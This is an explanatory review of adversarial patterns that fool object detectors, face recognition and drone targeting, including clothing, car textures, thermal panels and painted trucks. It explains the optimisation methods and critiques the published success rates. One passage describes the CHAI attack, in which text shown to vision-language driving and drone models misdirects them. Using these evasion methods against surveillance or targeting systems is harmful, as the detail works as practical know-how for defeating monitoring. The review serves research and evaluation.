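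The fairest test of transfer is SSD, a detector that the program had not used. On a standard set of photographs, SSD's mean average precision was 0.57 with plain grey squares on the objects, 0.37 with patches made by Thys's method, and 0.32 with AdvAD, a real but modest gain over Thys's method. The paper also reports a lead on Faster R-CNN, but AdvAD, unlike the competing patches, had trained on that model. Removing the adjustable weights made very little difference, changing the scores by less than 0.005.

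Zhu and colleagues printed the patches and filmed them on vehicles outdoors, in scenes with both people and vehicles, and on people indoors. They say the success rates were high but give no numbers, only example pictures. They also tried the patches on trucks in a driving simulator. None of these tests involved a road sign or a production car's recognition system, so AdvAD gives no reason yet to expect a better result than Wang's group got.

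### Signs that a model can read

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text and may treat the words on a sign as an instruction. Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, exploited this with a program that searches for misleading phrases to display in the model's view. The attack works through the meaning of the words, so people can read it too, unlike the stickers on Eykholt's stop sign. The researchers used it to misdirect vision-language systems for driving and drones, and also tested it on a real robotic vehicle.

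## Can clothing or make-up hide a person from a camera?

Clothes with printed patterns can hide people from some person detectors, but a camera system may still recognise the wearer's face. Make-up and printed glasses can interfere with face recognition, although most of the evidence comes from simulations and laboratory tests. Press reports often treat avoiding person detection and avoiding face recognition as the same thing.

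### Person, face and identity

A camera system may detect a person, detect a face, or identify whose face it is, often with a separate model for each task. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps in face recognition. The program draws a box around each face in the image, then locates the eyes, nose and mouth and uses them to produce a frontal view. A network converts the face into a faceprint, a list of numbers meant to be unique to that person, and the program compares it with stored faceprints. A phone compares its owner's face with one faceprint, while police scanning a crowd compare each face with a list of them.

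None of these steps looks for a body. A jumper that hides its wearer from a person detector therefore leaves the face as recognisable as before. (An exception would be a system that first looks for people and then searches for faces only inside the boxes it has drawn around them.)

Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing* repeats the claim in its headline, but the test it reports used YOLO, which detects people and other objects. Core77's *Fooling Facial Recognition by Wearing Ugly Clothing No Mask Necessary* calls YOLO "just one of many facial recognition systems". Researchers make similar mistakes. Petrelli and colleagues list a 2020 T-shirt by Xu and colleagues among patches for impersonating a specific person, though Xu's group designed it to hide people from object detectors.

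Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* describes an informal test in which a product's success depended on the recognition task. A reporter set an Imou home security camera to alert her phone whenever it detected a human, then walked past it in various products. All the clothes from two brands, Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing, prevented the alert, but they failed against a program that estimated the pose of her body. A pair of Reflectacles glasses did not prevent the alert, though they stopped her iPhone from recognising her. These glasses interfere with the infrared light that some cameras use to map a face, so they may do nothing against an ordinary camera.

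### From a cardboard square to a whole outfit

Besides having to be held in the right place, the cardboard patch that Thys and colleagues made in 2019 was useless from behind.

Xu and colleagues printed their pattern on a T-shirt, which kept it in place but introduced a new problem. Turning or tilting a flat square keeps its straight lines straight, but folds in cloth bend them. The researchers tracked how a shirt deformed as its wearer moved, then applied the same deformations to candidate patterns during the optimisation. They did this with a thin plate spline, according to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026). In its standard form, this is

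$$f(p) = a + Bp + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i^2 \log r_i$$

Here p is a point on the flat pattern, f(p) is its position in the video frame, and rᵢ is the distance from p to the i-th tracked point. The first two terms shift, turn and stretch the whole pattern, and the sum adds the bending. The program computes a, B and the weights wᵢ so that every tracked point lands at its recorded position in the frame, while the surface between the points bends as little as possible. Expectation over transformation can then include folding among the transformations it averages over.

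In the same year, Wu and colleagues made a pullover they called an "invisibility cloak". Their program, described in the University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak*, ran much the same loop as Thys and colleagues' program, using photographs from COCO. It lowered the objectness score of every default box shape the detector uses, which deals with the spare boxes. On their web page, written like a clothing advertisement, the researchers claim that the pattern evades most common detectors, but the demonstration there uses only YOLOv2. Their wider study also tested whether patterns transferred to other detectors, in images and on printed materials.

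A pattern on the chest is hidden from the camera when the wearer turns around. AdvTexture (2022) repeats its pattern over the whole garment so that some of it faces the camera from every side (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*). AdvCaT (2023) also covers the whole garment but looks like ordinary camouflage. It uses a Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface into cells around a set of points, and optimises those points.

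### How much of the effect is coverage?

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these patterns on a virtual person placed in photographs of outdoor scenes. The figures below show the share of images in which YOLOv5 missed the person.

| Pattern | Not repeated | Covering all the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Thys's patch (2019) | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| AdvTexture (2022) | 39.1% | 96.9% |
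| AdvReal, a recent patch | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| AdvCaT (2023) | – | 73.6% |
| AdvTiles (2026) | – | 97.5% |
| Random camouflage | – | 12.8% |

Coverage matters a great deal. Thys's patch did no better than random camouflage until Wang and colleagues repeated it over all the clothing. But coverage alone isn't enough, because the random camouflage covered just as much.

The paper presents AdvTiles as the strongest attack, but AdvTexture and AdvReal did about as well once repeated over the clothes, with differences within the reported margins. The advantage of AdvTiles over them is that it looks like camouflage, without the loss of strength seen in AdvCaT. The comparison may also favour AdvTiles, since its program optimised the pattern on the same kind of rendered images that Wang and colleagues used for the test.

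The success rate also doesn't count false "person" boxes. Each image contained one person, so the paper's precision and recall figures can be used to estimate the number of false boxes. Over 1,000 images with AdvTiles, YOLOv5 would find 25 people and draw about 76 false boxes. With the repeated AdvTexture pattern, it would find 31 people and draw about 18 false boxes. Someone who wanted to avoid setting off an alarm might prefer AdvTexture, although the precision figure for AdvTiles has a wide margin of error. AdvReal without repetition would be a poor choice because it would produce about 860 false boxes.

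AdvTiles builds its camouflage from 76 small square tiles, each with patches of colour from a fixed set. The program adjusts the position, size and outline of the patches in each tile, and chooses which tile goes in each cell of a grid. It penalises neighbouring tiles whose edges don't match. Each cell can hold only one tile, and a choice like this normally gives the program no gradient to follow. To provide one, Wang and colleagues give each tile a score, which the program converts into a probability. If tile A has a probability of 73% and tile B 27%, the picture shows only tile A, but the program computes the gradient as if the cell contained a 73:27 blend. The gradient can then show that B would have worked better. The program sharpens the probabilities during optimisation, so the same scores might later give 98% and 2%.

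The pattern works less well from farther away. In a separate set of simulations, AdvTiles hid the virtual person in 95.9% of images at 3 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres. Random camouflage hid the person more often as distance increased, in 16.8% of images at 3 metres and 32.2% at 9 metres, so the computed pattern accounts for only about half of AdvTiles's success at 9 metres. AdvCaT, at 29.1%, did no better than random camouflage at that distance. When the person was viewed directly from the side, random camouflage hid them in almost half the images. Without an unoptimised pattern for comparison, a study's results can therefore make the optimisation look much more effective than it was.

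All these figures come from images, but Wang and colleagues also had the AdvTiles pattern made into clothes and filmed people wearing them indoors and outdoors. The clothes hid their wearers more than 90% of the time at most angles around the body. Printed AdvCaT clothes varied widely in success with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is good evidence that a printed outfit can work from all sides. However, the main paper breaks these results down only by angle, and distance was the bigger weakness in the simulations. Printed patches also lost much of their effect by 9 metres in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

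A camouflage print is one way to make such clothes less conspicuous. Another is to use heat-sensitive dye. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until a built-in heater makes the pattern appear.

### A camouflage pattern that nobody has printed

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* takes a simpler approach than AdvTiles. Its program starts with 256 points in a square, gives each a colour from a fixed camouflage palette, and moves only the points. In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point. Here it takes a weighted average, in which point i has the weight

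$$w_i(p) = \frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}$$

where dᵢ(p) is the distance from pixel p to point i and τ, set to 0.001, controls how sharp the borders are. Suppose the two nearest points are 0.010 and 0.012 away, with the square's side as 1. They get weights of 88% and 12%. The border is slightly blurred, so moving a point changes the colours near it gradually, and the program has a gradient to follow.

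The researchers optimised the patterns against YOLOv10 and compared each with random Voronoi patterns in the same colours. The ranges below cover five palettes.

| Where the pattern was | AP, random pattern | AP, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted onto people in photographs | 0.45 | 0.39–0.42 |
| On the clothes of computer-generated people | 0.59–0.70 | 0.26–0.29 |
| On the same people, with new backgrounds | 0.86–0.89 | 0.38–0.51 |

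Here too, the pattern worked much better as clothing than as a pasted square. The researchers had also optimised the pattern in the first row as a pasted square. When they moved it onto the clothes, AP fell by only 0.06 to 0.08, so coverage can't fully explain the difference. Optimising a pattern as it will be worn probably helps, though the clothing patterns also had more training images.

Colour may be a problem for anyone printing these patterns. Replacing the whole palette removed nearly all the effect, even with the same shapes. Changing one colour could raise the detector's average precision (AP) by about 0.17, making the camouflage less effective. Dyes, washing and coloured light all change how cloth looks to a camera, and no one has yet tested this pattern on a real garment. The researchers state that they do not claim it would hide anyone in the real world.

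### Hiding a face

Adam Harvey's CV Dazzle (2010), named after the dazzle ships, combined asymmetric hairstyles with bold make-up to evade the Viola–Jones face detector. This older program compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in an image. In most faces, for example, the eyes form a darker band above the cheeks. The program rejects any area that fails one of a series of such tests, so hair across the nose or a pale shape over one eye could make it miss the face, leaving the system with nothing to identify. Newer face detectors are neural networks that learn from a wide range of faces, so success against Viola–Jones does not show that the same make-up would work today.

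In a later project, Harvey left the face unchanged. He explains in ITPro's *Artist creates anti-surveillance clothing* that camouflage can also change what surrounds the figure. He and the group Hyphen-Labs designed HyperFace, a textile print with about 1,200 shapes resembling faces, according to BusinessGhana's *How what you wear can help you avoid surveillance*. The print might draw the detector's attention from the real face, but a system that checks every face it finds can still check the real one. HyperFace never went on sale. The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* quotes the project website's explanation that "its value as camouflage was temporary and has now passed".

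Other attacks let the system find the face and interfere with the faceprint instead. A common way to compare two faceprints u and v is the cosine distance

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 0 if they point in the same direction. The system reports a match if the distance is below a threshold, say 0.4. If a camera image of Anna is 0.25 from her stored faceprint, an attack has to push it only 0.15 further away to stop the match. To pass as Beth, whose faceprint might be 0.9 away, Anna would have to bring that distance down by more than 0.5. Impersonation is therefore usually harder than dodging. But dodging can also go wrong if the altered faceprint happens to match a third person on the list.

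In 2016 Sharif and colleagues put a computed pattern on the printed frames of glasses, which let the wearer change how a model classified their face without covering it. Petrelli and colleagues point out that the test used ideal conditions, with perfect light and the person and camera in fixed positions. Making such glasses also takes some computing skill.

Later accessories are designed using more elaborate simulations. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes stickers optimised to withstand changes in colour, light and shape, and fabric masks with patterns that a program fits to the contours of the face. Some methods use an image generator to keep the pattern close to natural facial features, which helps it work against the target model as well as the substitute model the attacker used to design it.

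*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes face patterns meant to be simple enough for people to copy. The researchers' program varies only a pattern's colour, shape and angle, rather than every pixel, and places it on suitable parts of the face. It looks for patterns that cause errors in several face recognition models at once. In simulation, the patterns substantially reduced the performance of every model. The researchers claim only "promising results" from tests on real people, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

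Petrelli and colleagues asked designers how people who knew nothing about the software might avoid recognition. The designers came up with 120 ideas. The researchers made rough versions of 50, wore them in front of the software in the laboratory, and found 19 that worked. They turned these into seven disguises and had 14 people wear them past cameras in a corridor, in a hall and at an entrance gate. The recognition software did poorly in the corridor and the hall, so a missed match there would be weak evidence that the disguise worked. They ran the larger test, with 39 people of different ethnicities, only at the gate, using three open-source recognition models.

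The researchers got some results that contradicted earlier papers on similar objects. They think the computed pattern matters more than whether it is on a mask, glasses or the skin. This is plausible, since their own disguises had no computed pattern, but they also changed the setting by having participants walk towards a camera, while many earlier tests used still faces or stored photographs.

A disguise that worked a few years ago may also have to fool better software now. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2018 British police trial in which only 8 of 42 reported matches were correct, and a 2022 street test in London that correctly identified 89% of a group of volunteers. The two figures are not comparable, although Petrelli and colleagues call the change an impressive increase. The first is precision, the share of reported matches that were correct, and the second is closer to recall, the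 share of the people sought that the system found. A better sign of progress is the estimated false-match rate in the London test, which was 0.017% with a list of 10,000 faces.

### The clothes on sale

Cap_able, an Italian company founded by the designer Rachele Didero, sells knitwear with computed patterns. It claims that YOLO either fails to detect the wearer or detects an animal instead. According to the New York Sun, the company used YOLOv7 to develop the clothes. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that the company tests its clothes on YOLO and is still developing designs against other systems. The claim is plausible, since researchers have repeatedly fooled YOLO models with printed patterns. But it covers only the detection of people, and a pattern that fools one version of YOLO may not fool the next.

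In 2023 NtechLab, which sells face recognition software and so has an interest in the result, tried its product on Cap_able's promotional video and said it had detected every face, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. Both companies could be right, because a YOLO model can miss a body while a face detector finds the face.

Urban Privacy, a German label founded by the designer Nicole Scheller in 2017, takes an approach closer to that of HyperFace. Its Faception shirts are printed with many faces, which are meant to overload face recognition. The label also has an experimental coat with infrared lights in the hood, aimed at night-vision cameras. Digital Trends gives prices from €35 for a Faception T-shirt, compared with €560 for Cap_able's cheapest knitted top.

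Other sellers are entering the market. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, had raised more than $130,000 for a line of adversarial clothing by the end of August 2026, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. Person detection and face recognition are different problems, according to the programme's notes.

Jennifer Bell, a fashion researcher at the Nottingham School of Art & Design, objects that "none of these products are tried and tested", according to ShinyShiny's *Rise of ‘AI camouflage’* (2026). Mozilla's review is a small exception, but not a proper field test. One reporter tested the clothes with one consumer camera and compared them with her normal clothes, not with an equally loud pattern that no one had optimised. The review included Cap_able's clothes but gives no separate result for them. Nobody appears to have published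 an independent test of these products on the kind of camera network that police or railway stations use.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that the clothes are mostly "security theater" and that people will mistakenly rely on them. He adds that even a good test would not stay valid for long, because a software update could defeat the pattern. Harvey agrees that such camouflage is only a stopgap, according to Bluewin's *Are AI cameras overwhelmed by outfits like these?*. A new shirt also costs its owner more than a software update costs the camera's operator.

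The makers reply that protection is only part of the purpose. Didero wants to start a public debate, and argues that people can refuse cookies online but cannot opt out of cameras in the street. Her colleague at Urban Privacy, Daniel Preuß, also sees value in public discussion, even if a design is not completely secure. Scheller, quoted in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, thinks the clothes can protect people's identity and raise awareness because they are so eye-catching.

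This is a fair defence of the clothes as protest, since a protest depends on people noticing it and not on any detector. It doesn't support the claim that the clothes protect anyone. The two aims also partly conflict, because a loud jumper that hides its wearer from a person detector makes the wearer easier for a guard to spot on the screen.

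## Can paint hide a vehicle from a machine?

In late May 2026, Russian army trucks in Ukraine began appearing with bold black and white patterns, apparently to confuse drones that use image recognition. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether this works. Researchers have made detectors miss cars by covering the cars in computed patterns, but mostly in simulations or on scale models. There is no sign that anyone computed the patterns on the trucks.

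### Zebra stripes on supply trucks

A photograph shared on Telegram on 31 May shows a KAMAZ truck covered in zebra stripes. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026) says that pro-Russian bloggers had reported such paint since late May and claimed that it deceives the automatic tracking systems of enemy drones. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on KAMAZ and Ural trucks, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

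At the time, Ukraine was attacking Russian supplies up to 200 km behind the front with drones, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports. The operator of one type, the American-made Hornet, reportedly selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. Paint could therefore interfere with either the software's search for trucks or the final approach. Newdick thinks the Russians mainly want to avoid detection during the search.

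The stripes are unlikely to fool an operator who sees the truck on a screen, and every drone so far needs at least one human operator, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026). A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. The stripes also make trucks easier for people to see. Newdick adds that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. An operator using a thermal camera might not notice the paint, according to the Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*.

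Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may work better than many people realise, but that any one pattern would not work for long. Ukraine would need to retrain its model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. The swirling pattern that appeared after the stripes was probably not a response to retraining, although RFE/RL suggests it may have been. Newdick's article of 1 June, published only days after the first reports, already shows both patterns.

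It isn't clear which side this cycle favours. Paint is cheap, but Russia has to repaint every truck, while Ukraine can copy one retrained model to every drone. Ukraine could also train its models on computer-generated images of trucks in many patterns before the drones meet them in the field. Newdick says such training can be quick, but that nobody knows how well the models would cope with an endless supply of new patterns. The tactic has spread to some Russian drones, which now have dazzle paint, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist.

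Strike counts can't show whether the paint works, because there is no public figure for how many painted and unpainted trucks were on the road. Vesti.bg reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. Even a count of the striped trucks among them wouldn't show whether painted trucks were hit at a lower rate. The American dazzle figures from 1918 have the same gap.

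### Unfamiliar or optimised

Humphreys argues that the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution, so they no longer look like the model's training images. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, made a similar point to RFE/RL. He expects such a model to rely on cues like forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol. Its makers also have to keep it narrow, because a model trained on military buses shouldn't generalise to school buses.

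The stripes could plausibly cause errors for this reason, but a model doesn't necessarily fail on an unfamiliar image. The truck still has a cab, wheels and a shadow, and it is on a road. Stripes change its texture, which may matter a lot to a detector, but the remaining clues could be enough to recognise it. An optimised pattern is different because a program has repeatedly adjusted it to lower a detector's score. As in the toy classifier described earlier, computed changes have far more effect than random ones of the same size.

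Unnamed Ukrainian analysts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* say dazzle paint is practically pointless against machine vision, because the algorithms work on completely different principles from the naval rangefinders it was designed to mislead. But an unfamiliar pattern could still confuse a detector, even without creating the illusions dazzle was meant to produce.

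Camouflage can confuse a model without being optimised against it. In 2023 Russia put old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane, though she gave no figures.

Some studies of optimised patterns also give figures for unoptimised ones, which they include as controls. In *CNCA*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared several textures on a simulated Audi. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) put patterns on simulated people, who wore army camouflage, a pilot's cap and snow goggles in the "unoptimised" condition.

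| Simulated test | Ordinary appearance | Unoptimised camouflage | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, mean AP over six detectors | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.495 |
| Car, AP on YOLOv3, zebra-style texture | 0.712 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| Standing person, share of images in which Faster R-CNN found a person | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

On the cars, random camouflage lowered mean AP by 0.10, a little over a third of the drop with the optimised texture. That fraction ranged from a quarter to almost half, depending on the detector. An older optimised texture that covered only part of the car did worse than random camouflage, with a mean AP of 0.723. On the simulated people, ordinary camouflage lowered the detection rate by at most 6 percentage points across three poses and two versions of the detector.

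The zebra-style texture is the closest match to the Russian trucks, but its stripes aren't plain, because Lyu's program optimises textures against YOLOv3 as it creates them from a text prompt. The zebra prompt gave the weakest of six results, and "yellow black graffiti" gave the strongest, with an AP of 0.479. Plain stripes would presumably have had less effect than the optimised ones.

These results might underestimate the effect of stripes on a military detector. The detectors in Lyu's test were trained on COCO, whose training images include 43,867 cars of varied appearance (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *CCA*). A detector trained only on dark green trucks might be easier to confuse. But Vesti.bg says the Hornet's makers trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, which probably includes trucks covered in mud, nets and makeshift armour. A drone that has a truck in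 view for several seconds also gets many chances to detect it, so a modest drop in AP on single images might not protect the truck.

Painting one truck with an adversarial pattern is unlikely to hide the others in a convoy. Hu and colleagues painted one car in a simulated city centre and measured how well detectors found the unpainted cars around it. At locations not used to compute the pattern, YOLOv3 placed a box accurately in 63.2% of images when the painted car was a plain colour, 61.8% when it had random camouflage and 60.5% when it had the optimised pattern. The differences were even smaller for two other detectors. A drop of under 3 percentage points would hardly affect a drone's ability to find the other vehicles, although Hu and colleagues call the attack effective.

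### Fitting a texture to a car

Researchers can paste a flat patch into a photograph just by rotating and stretching it, but a texture on a car has to follow the bonnet, doors and roof, and a different part of it is visible from each side. They therefore use a 3D model, as with the AdvTiles clothes. The model's surface is a mesh of small polygons, and a UV map records which part of a flat image, the texture, belongs on each polygon. A program called a renderer then calculates how the car would look from a given camera position.

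The renderers in most simulators do not provide a gradient, so the attacker can't tell how a change to the texture would affect the detector's score. CAMOU, a method that Yang Zhang, Hassan Foroosh and Boqing Gong published in 2019, got around this by training a second neural network to imitate the renderer and detector together. The network learned to predict the score from the camouflage, and the attacker could use its gradient. Hu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CAMOU, point out that the result depends heavily on how accurate the imitation is. Training the network and the camouflage together can also leave both stuck at a poor solution. Hu and colleagues' own program instead tries many variations of the camouflage and estimates the gradient from the resulting scores.

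More recent methods use a differentiable renderer, which does provide a gradient. In simplified form, it calculates the brightness of pixel p in the picture as

$$I_p = s_p \sum_k w_{pk} T_k$$

where T_k is the value of the k-th pixel of the texture, w_pk is its share of pixel p from this camera position, and s_p is the strength of the light. If L is the detector's score, the gradient for that texture pixel is

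$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T_k} = \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_p}\, s_p\, w_{pk}$$

Suppose a pixel in the picture has a gradient of 0.5, the light is 0.8, and two texture pixels contribute 75% and 25% of its colour. Those texture pixels receive gradients of 0.30 and 0.10. A texture pixel on the far side of the car is out of view and receives no gradient until the program moves the camera, so the program has to average over views from all around the car.

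According to Lyu and colleagues, a 2021 method optimised only part of the vehicle's surface. In 2022 FCA covered the whole car, and DTA added a renderer that could reproduce shadows and fog. ACTIVE (2023) improved how the texture fits the car and smoothed the pattern. Realistic rendering seems to matter, since FCA's mean AP in Lyu's test was 0.650, compared with 0.541 for DTA and 0.504 for ACTIVE, where a lower score means better camouflage.

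Lyu's own method, CNCA, uses a diffusion model to produce the texture. The program feeds the diffusion model a text prompt and a list of adjustable numbers, wraps the resulting texture around the car, and renders it in the same camera position as an image from a driving simulator. Another network adds the light, shadow and fog from the original image. The program then pastes the car back onto its background, runs YOLOv3, and calculates

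$$D = \text{IoU} \times c \times o \qquad L = -\log(1 - \max D)$$

for the predicted boxes, where c is the class score and o the objectness score. If the best box has a D of 0.9, the loss is 2.30, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. Only the best box counts at each step, but once its value drops, another box becomes the best and the program works on that one. The gradient goes back through the detector, renderer and diffusion model to the adjustable numbers. The program used 40,960 simulated images in 16 combinations of sun height and fog.

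A limit on the size of these numbers keeps the texture close to the prompt. Lyu and colleagues say that relaxing the limit makes the attack stronger and the car less natural, but their figures show the attack getting stronger only up to a point. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered AP on YOLOv3 from 0.606 to 0.449, but with no limit AP was 0.520, which means the attack was weaker than at 0.5. In a survey of 45 people, the camouflage scored only 2.84 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with about 2 for the older patterns and 4.68 for ordinary paint.

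### Two real cars and some models

Huang and colleagues ran one of the few tests on full-sized cars. They computed a pattern to fool the detector Faster R-CNN and put it on a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, leaving the windows, lights and tyres uncovered. They took 120 photographs in five places, from 8 to 12 metres away and up to 45° to either side. The detector recognised the cars every time without the pattern, but with it recognised them as cars in only 29 photographs (24%) and 26% of video frames.

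This is good evidence that a computed pattern can work on a real car at close range. However, the researchers didn't try an ordinary loud pattern on the cars, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from optimisation. Their results with simulated people suggest that most of it did. They also counted any wrong label as a success, and in their example pictures the detector labels the cars as birds. A system that avoids every obstacle could still react to a car labelled as a bird. The photographs also show the cars from much closer than the distance at which a drone usually starts its search.

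Lyu and colleagues tested their camouflage physically on 1:12 models of the Audi, taking 96 photographs of each. Average precision on YOLOv3 fell from 0.705 with normal paint to 0.363 with the optimised texture. On four detectors they had not used to optimise the texture, it fell by 0.22 to 0.47. They report no physical result for random camouflage, and a small model can't reproduce the dirt, haze and long distances of a real road.

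### Seen from above

A vehicle in an overhead image may be only a few pixels wide. If each pixel covers 15 cm of ground, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up 30 by 12 pixels. A patch 1.2 metres square on its roof covers 8 by 8 pixels, so any detail in the pattern smaller than a pixel blurs away. But an overhead camera's view of a roof varies less than a street-level camera's view of a whole car, which should help a flat patch.

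*ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to train detectors against such patches, describes a realistic attacker who wants to hide their own car from a fixed traffic camera that looks down on the street. The attacker computes a patch, prints it and attaches it to the car's roof, without knowing which defences the operator uses.

The patch doesn't have to be on the vehicle. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares a patch on the roof, a patch around the car and a pair of patches on either side. Woo and Lee used a version of YOLOv3 with extra training on overhead images of cars. Their program adjusted the patches to lower the highest objectness score in the image, with the usual penalties for noise and unprintable colours.

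In digital images, the patch around the car worked best, reducing objectness by 85.5% on average. In physical tests, the roof patch remained more effective, which Woo and Lee attribute to its consistent visibility. They report an objectness score ratio of 0.197 to 0.343 for it. If this is the score with the patch divided by the score without it, the patch would lower an objectness of 0.9 to between 0.18 and 0.31. A patch on the ground around a car also stays behind when the car drives off. Simulating weather while optimising the patches did not necessarily improve them.

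The 2026 study of printable decals on model vehicles showed that overhead tests also need a plain object of the same size as a control. A patch may even reveal the vehicle, because 2022 research on overhead images found that a detector can pick out the patches themselves, much as a drone could be trained to look for zebra stripes.

### Patterns for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, so a printed pattern that is vivid to an ordinary camera may be almost invisible to it. Newdick notes that striped paint may not affect infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. An infrared pattern has to change either the temperature of the surface or its emissivity, which measures how strongly the surface radiates at a given temperature. A surface with low emissivity, such as metal foil, radiates less and reflects more of its surroundings. For small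 temperature differences, its apparent temperature is roughly

$$T_{app} \approx \varepsilon T + (1 - \varepsilon)\,T_s$$

where ε is the emissivity, T the real temperature and T_s the temperature of the surroundings it reflects. Suppose a surface is at 32°C and its surroundings are at 22°C. With an emissivity of 0.90 it appears to be at 31°C, and with 0.58 it appears to be at 27.8°C. The contrast disappears if the surface and its surroundings are equally warm.

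In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity can be changed electrically by up to 0.32. They measured temperature contrasts of 2 to 3°C between the cells, about what this formula predicts for a warm body in mild surroundings. Their program computes a pattern of light and dark cells that makes the detector network's internal features for a person resemble those for the background. The panel can display one pattern in the countryside and another in a city.

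The patterns were tested on people rather than vehicles. In digital images, the optimised pattern hid people from YOLOv5 81% of the time, compared with 5% for a random patch. It hid them from the newer YOLOv8 only 24% of the time.

The researchers first made fixed patches from foil and tape, then tested the switchable panel. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded outdoors.

| Pattern | Fixed patch, countryside | Fixed patch, city | Panel, countryside | Panel, city |
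|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the countryside | 91.2% | 31.0% | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Made for the city | 68.6% | 80.4% | 68.6% | 56.3% |

The background makes a large difference, and the panel did worse than the fixed patches when both showed the right pattern for the setting. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the panel's best result in these outdoor tests was 82.4%. They also say that switching patterns improves the success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, but that is the gain over showing the wrong pattern. If the two settings are weighted equally, a panel that switches would succeed 69% of the time, compared with 62% for one that always shows the same pattern, a gain of only 7 points.

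Most of the detailed distance tests covered 2 to 8 metres, though the researchers say the patterns behaved consistently beyond 15 metres. A truck differs from a person in having a hot engine and exhaust and much more surface to cover. Other researchers have designed infrared stickers for cars, according to Chen and colleagues, but this panel's results apply only to pedestrians. The panel works only in long-wave infrared, so an ordinary camera could still detect the person wearing it.

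## Does a pattern still work on a model or in a scene it was not made for?

A pattern usually works much less well on a model or in a scene it was not made for. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a driving simulator to test ACTIVE, a 2023 car texture designed to work on many detectors. The texture cut Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) by 82%, but YOLOv5's by only 16%. Changing the scene can matter as much as changing the model. This is often hard to see in published success rates, because researchers test under different conditions and count success in different ways.

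### Three figures for one result

Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 people without a patch and 50 with it. A study that counts every miss reports a success rate of 50%. But the detector would have missed 20 people anyway, so the patch's own effect is 30 percentage points. The patch could only hide the 80 people whom the detector would have found, and it hid 30 of them, or 37.5%. (This assumes that the patch doesn't also help the detector find someone it had missed.)

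All three figures are in use. The success rates for AdvTiles clothing are raw rates, the first kind. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, subtract the failures that occur without a patch, which gives 30 points in the example. Lian and colleagues divide the drop by the starting score, which gives 37.5%. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, count only the objects that the detector finds without a patch, and report the share it then misses or mislabels. In one of their results, which is close to the example, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of road signs without a patch and 50.5% with one, and they report a success rate of 39.2%.

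The same paper shows that a patch's effect also depends on the rest of the set-up. Hingun and colleagues built two versions of their test from the same street photographs, both with patches 10 inches square. When Faster R-CNN had to sort the signs into 11 groups by shape and size, the patch raised the share of missed signs by 30 percentage points. When it had to sort them into 100 types, the share rose by 11 points, from 4.3% to 15.4%. The researchers also computed the patches from 50 photographs per group in the first version but only five per type in the second, so it's unclear which difference matters more.

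Studies also differ in distance and score threshold. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same detector misses the object when there is no patch, at the same threshold and from the same viewpoints.

### Looking for what models share

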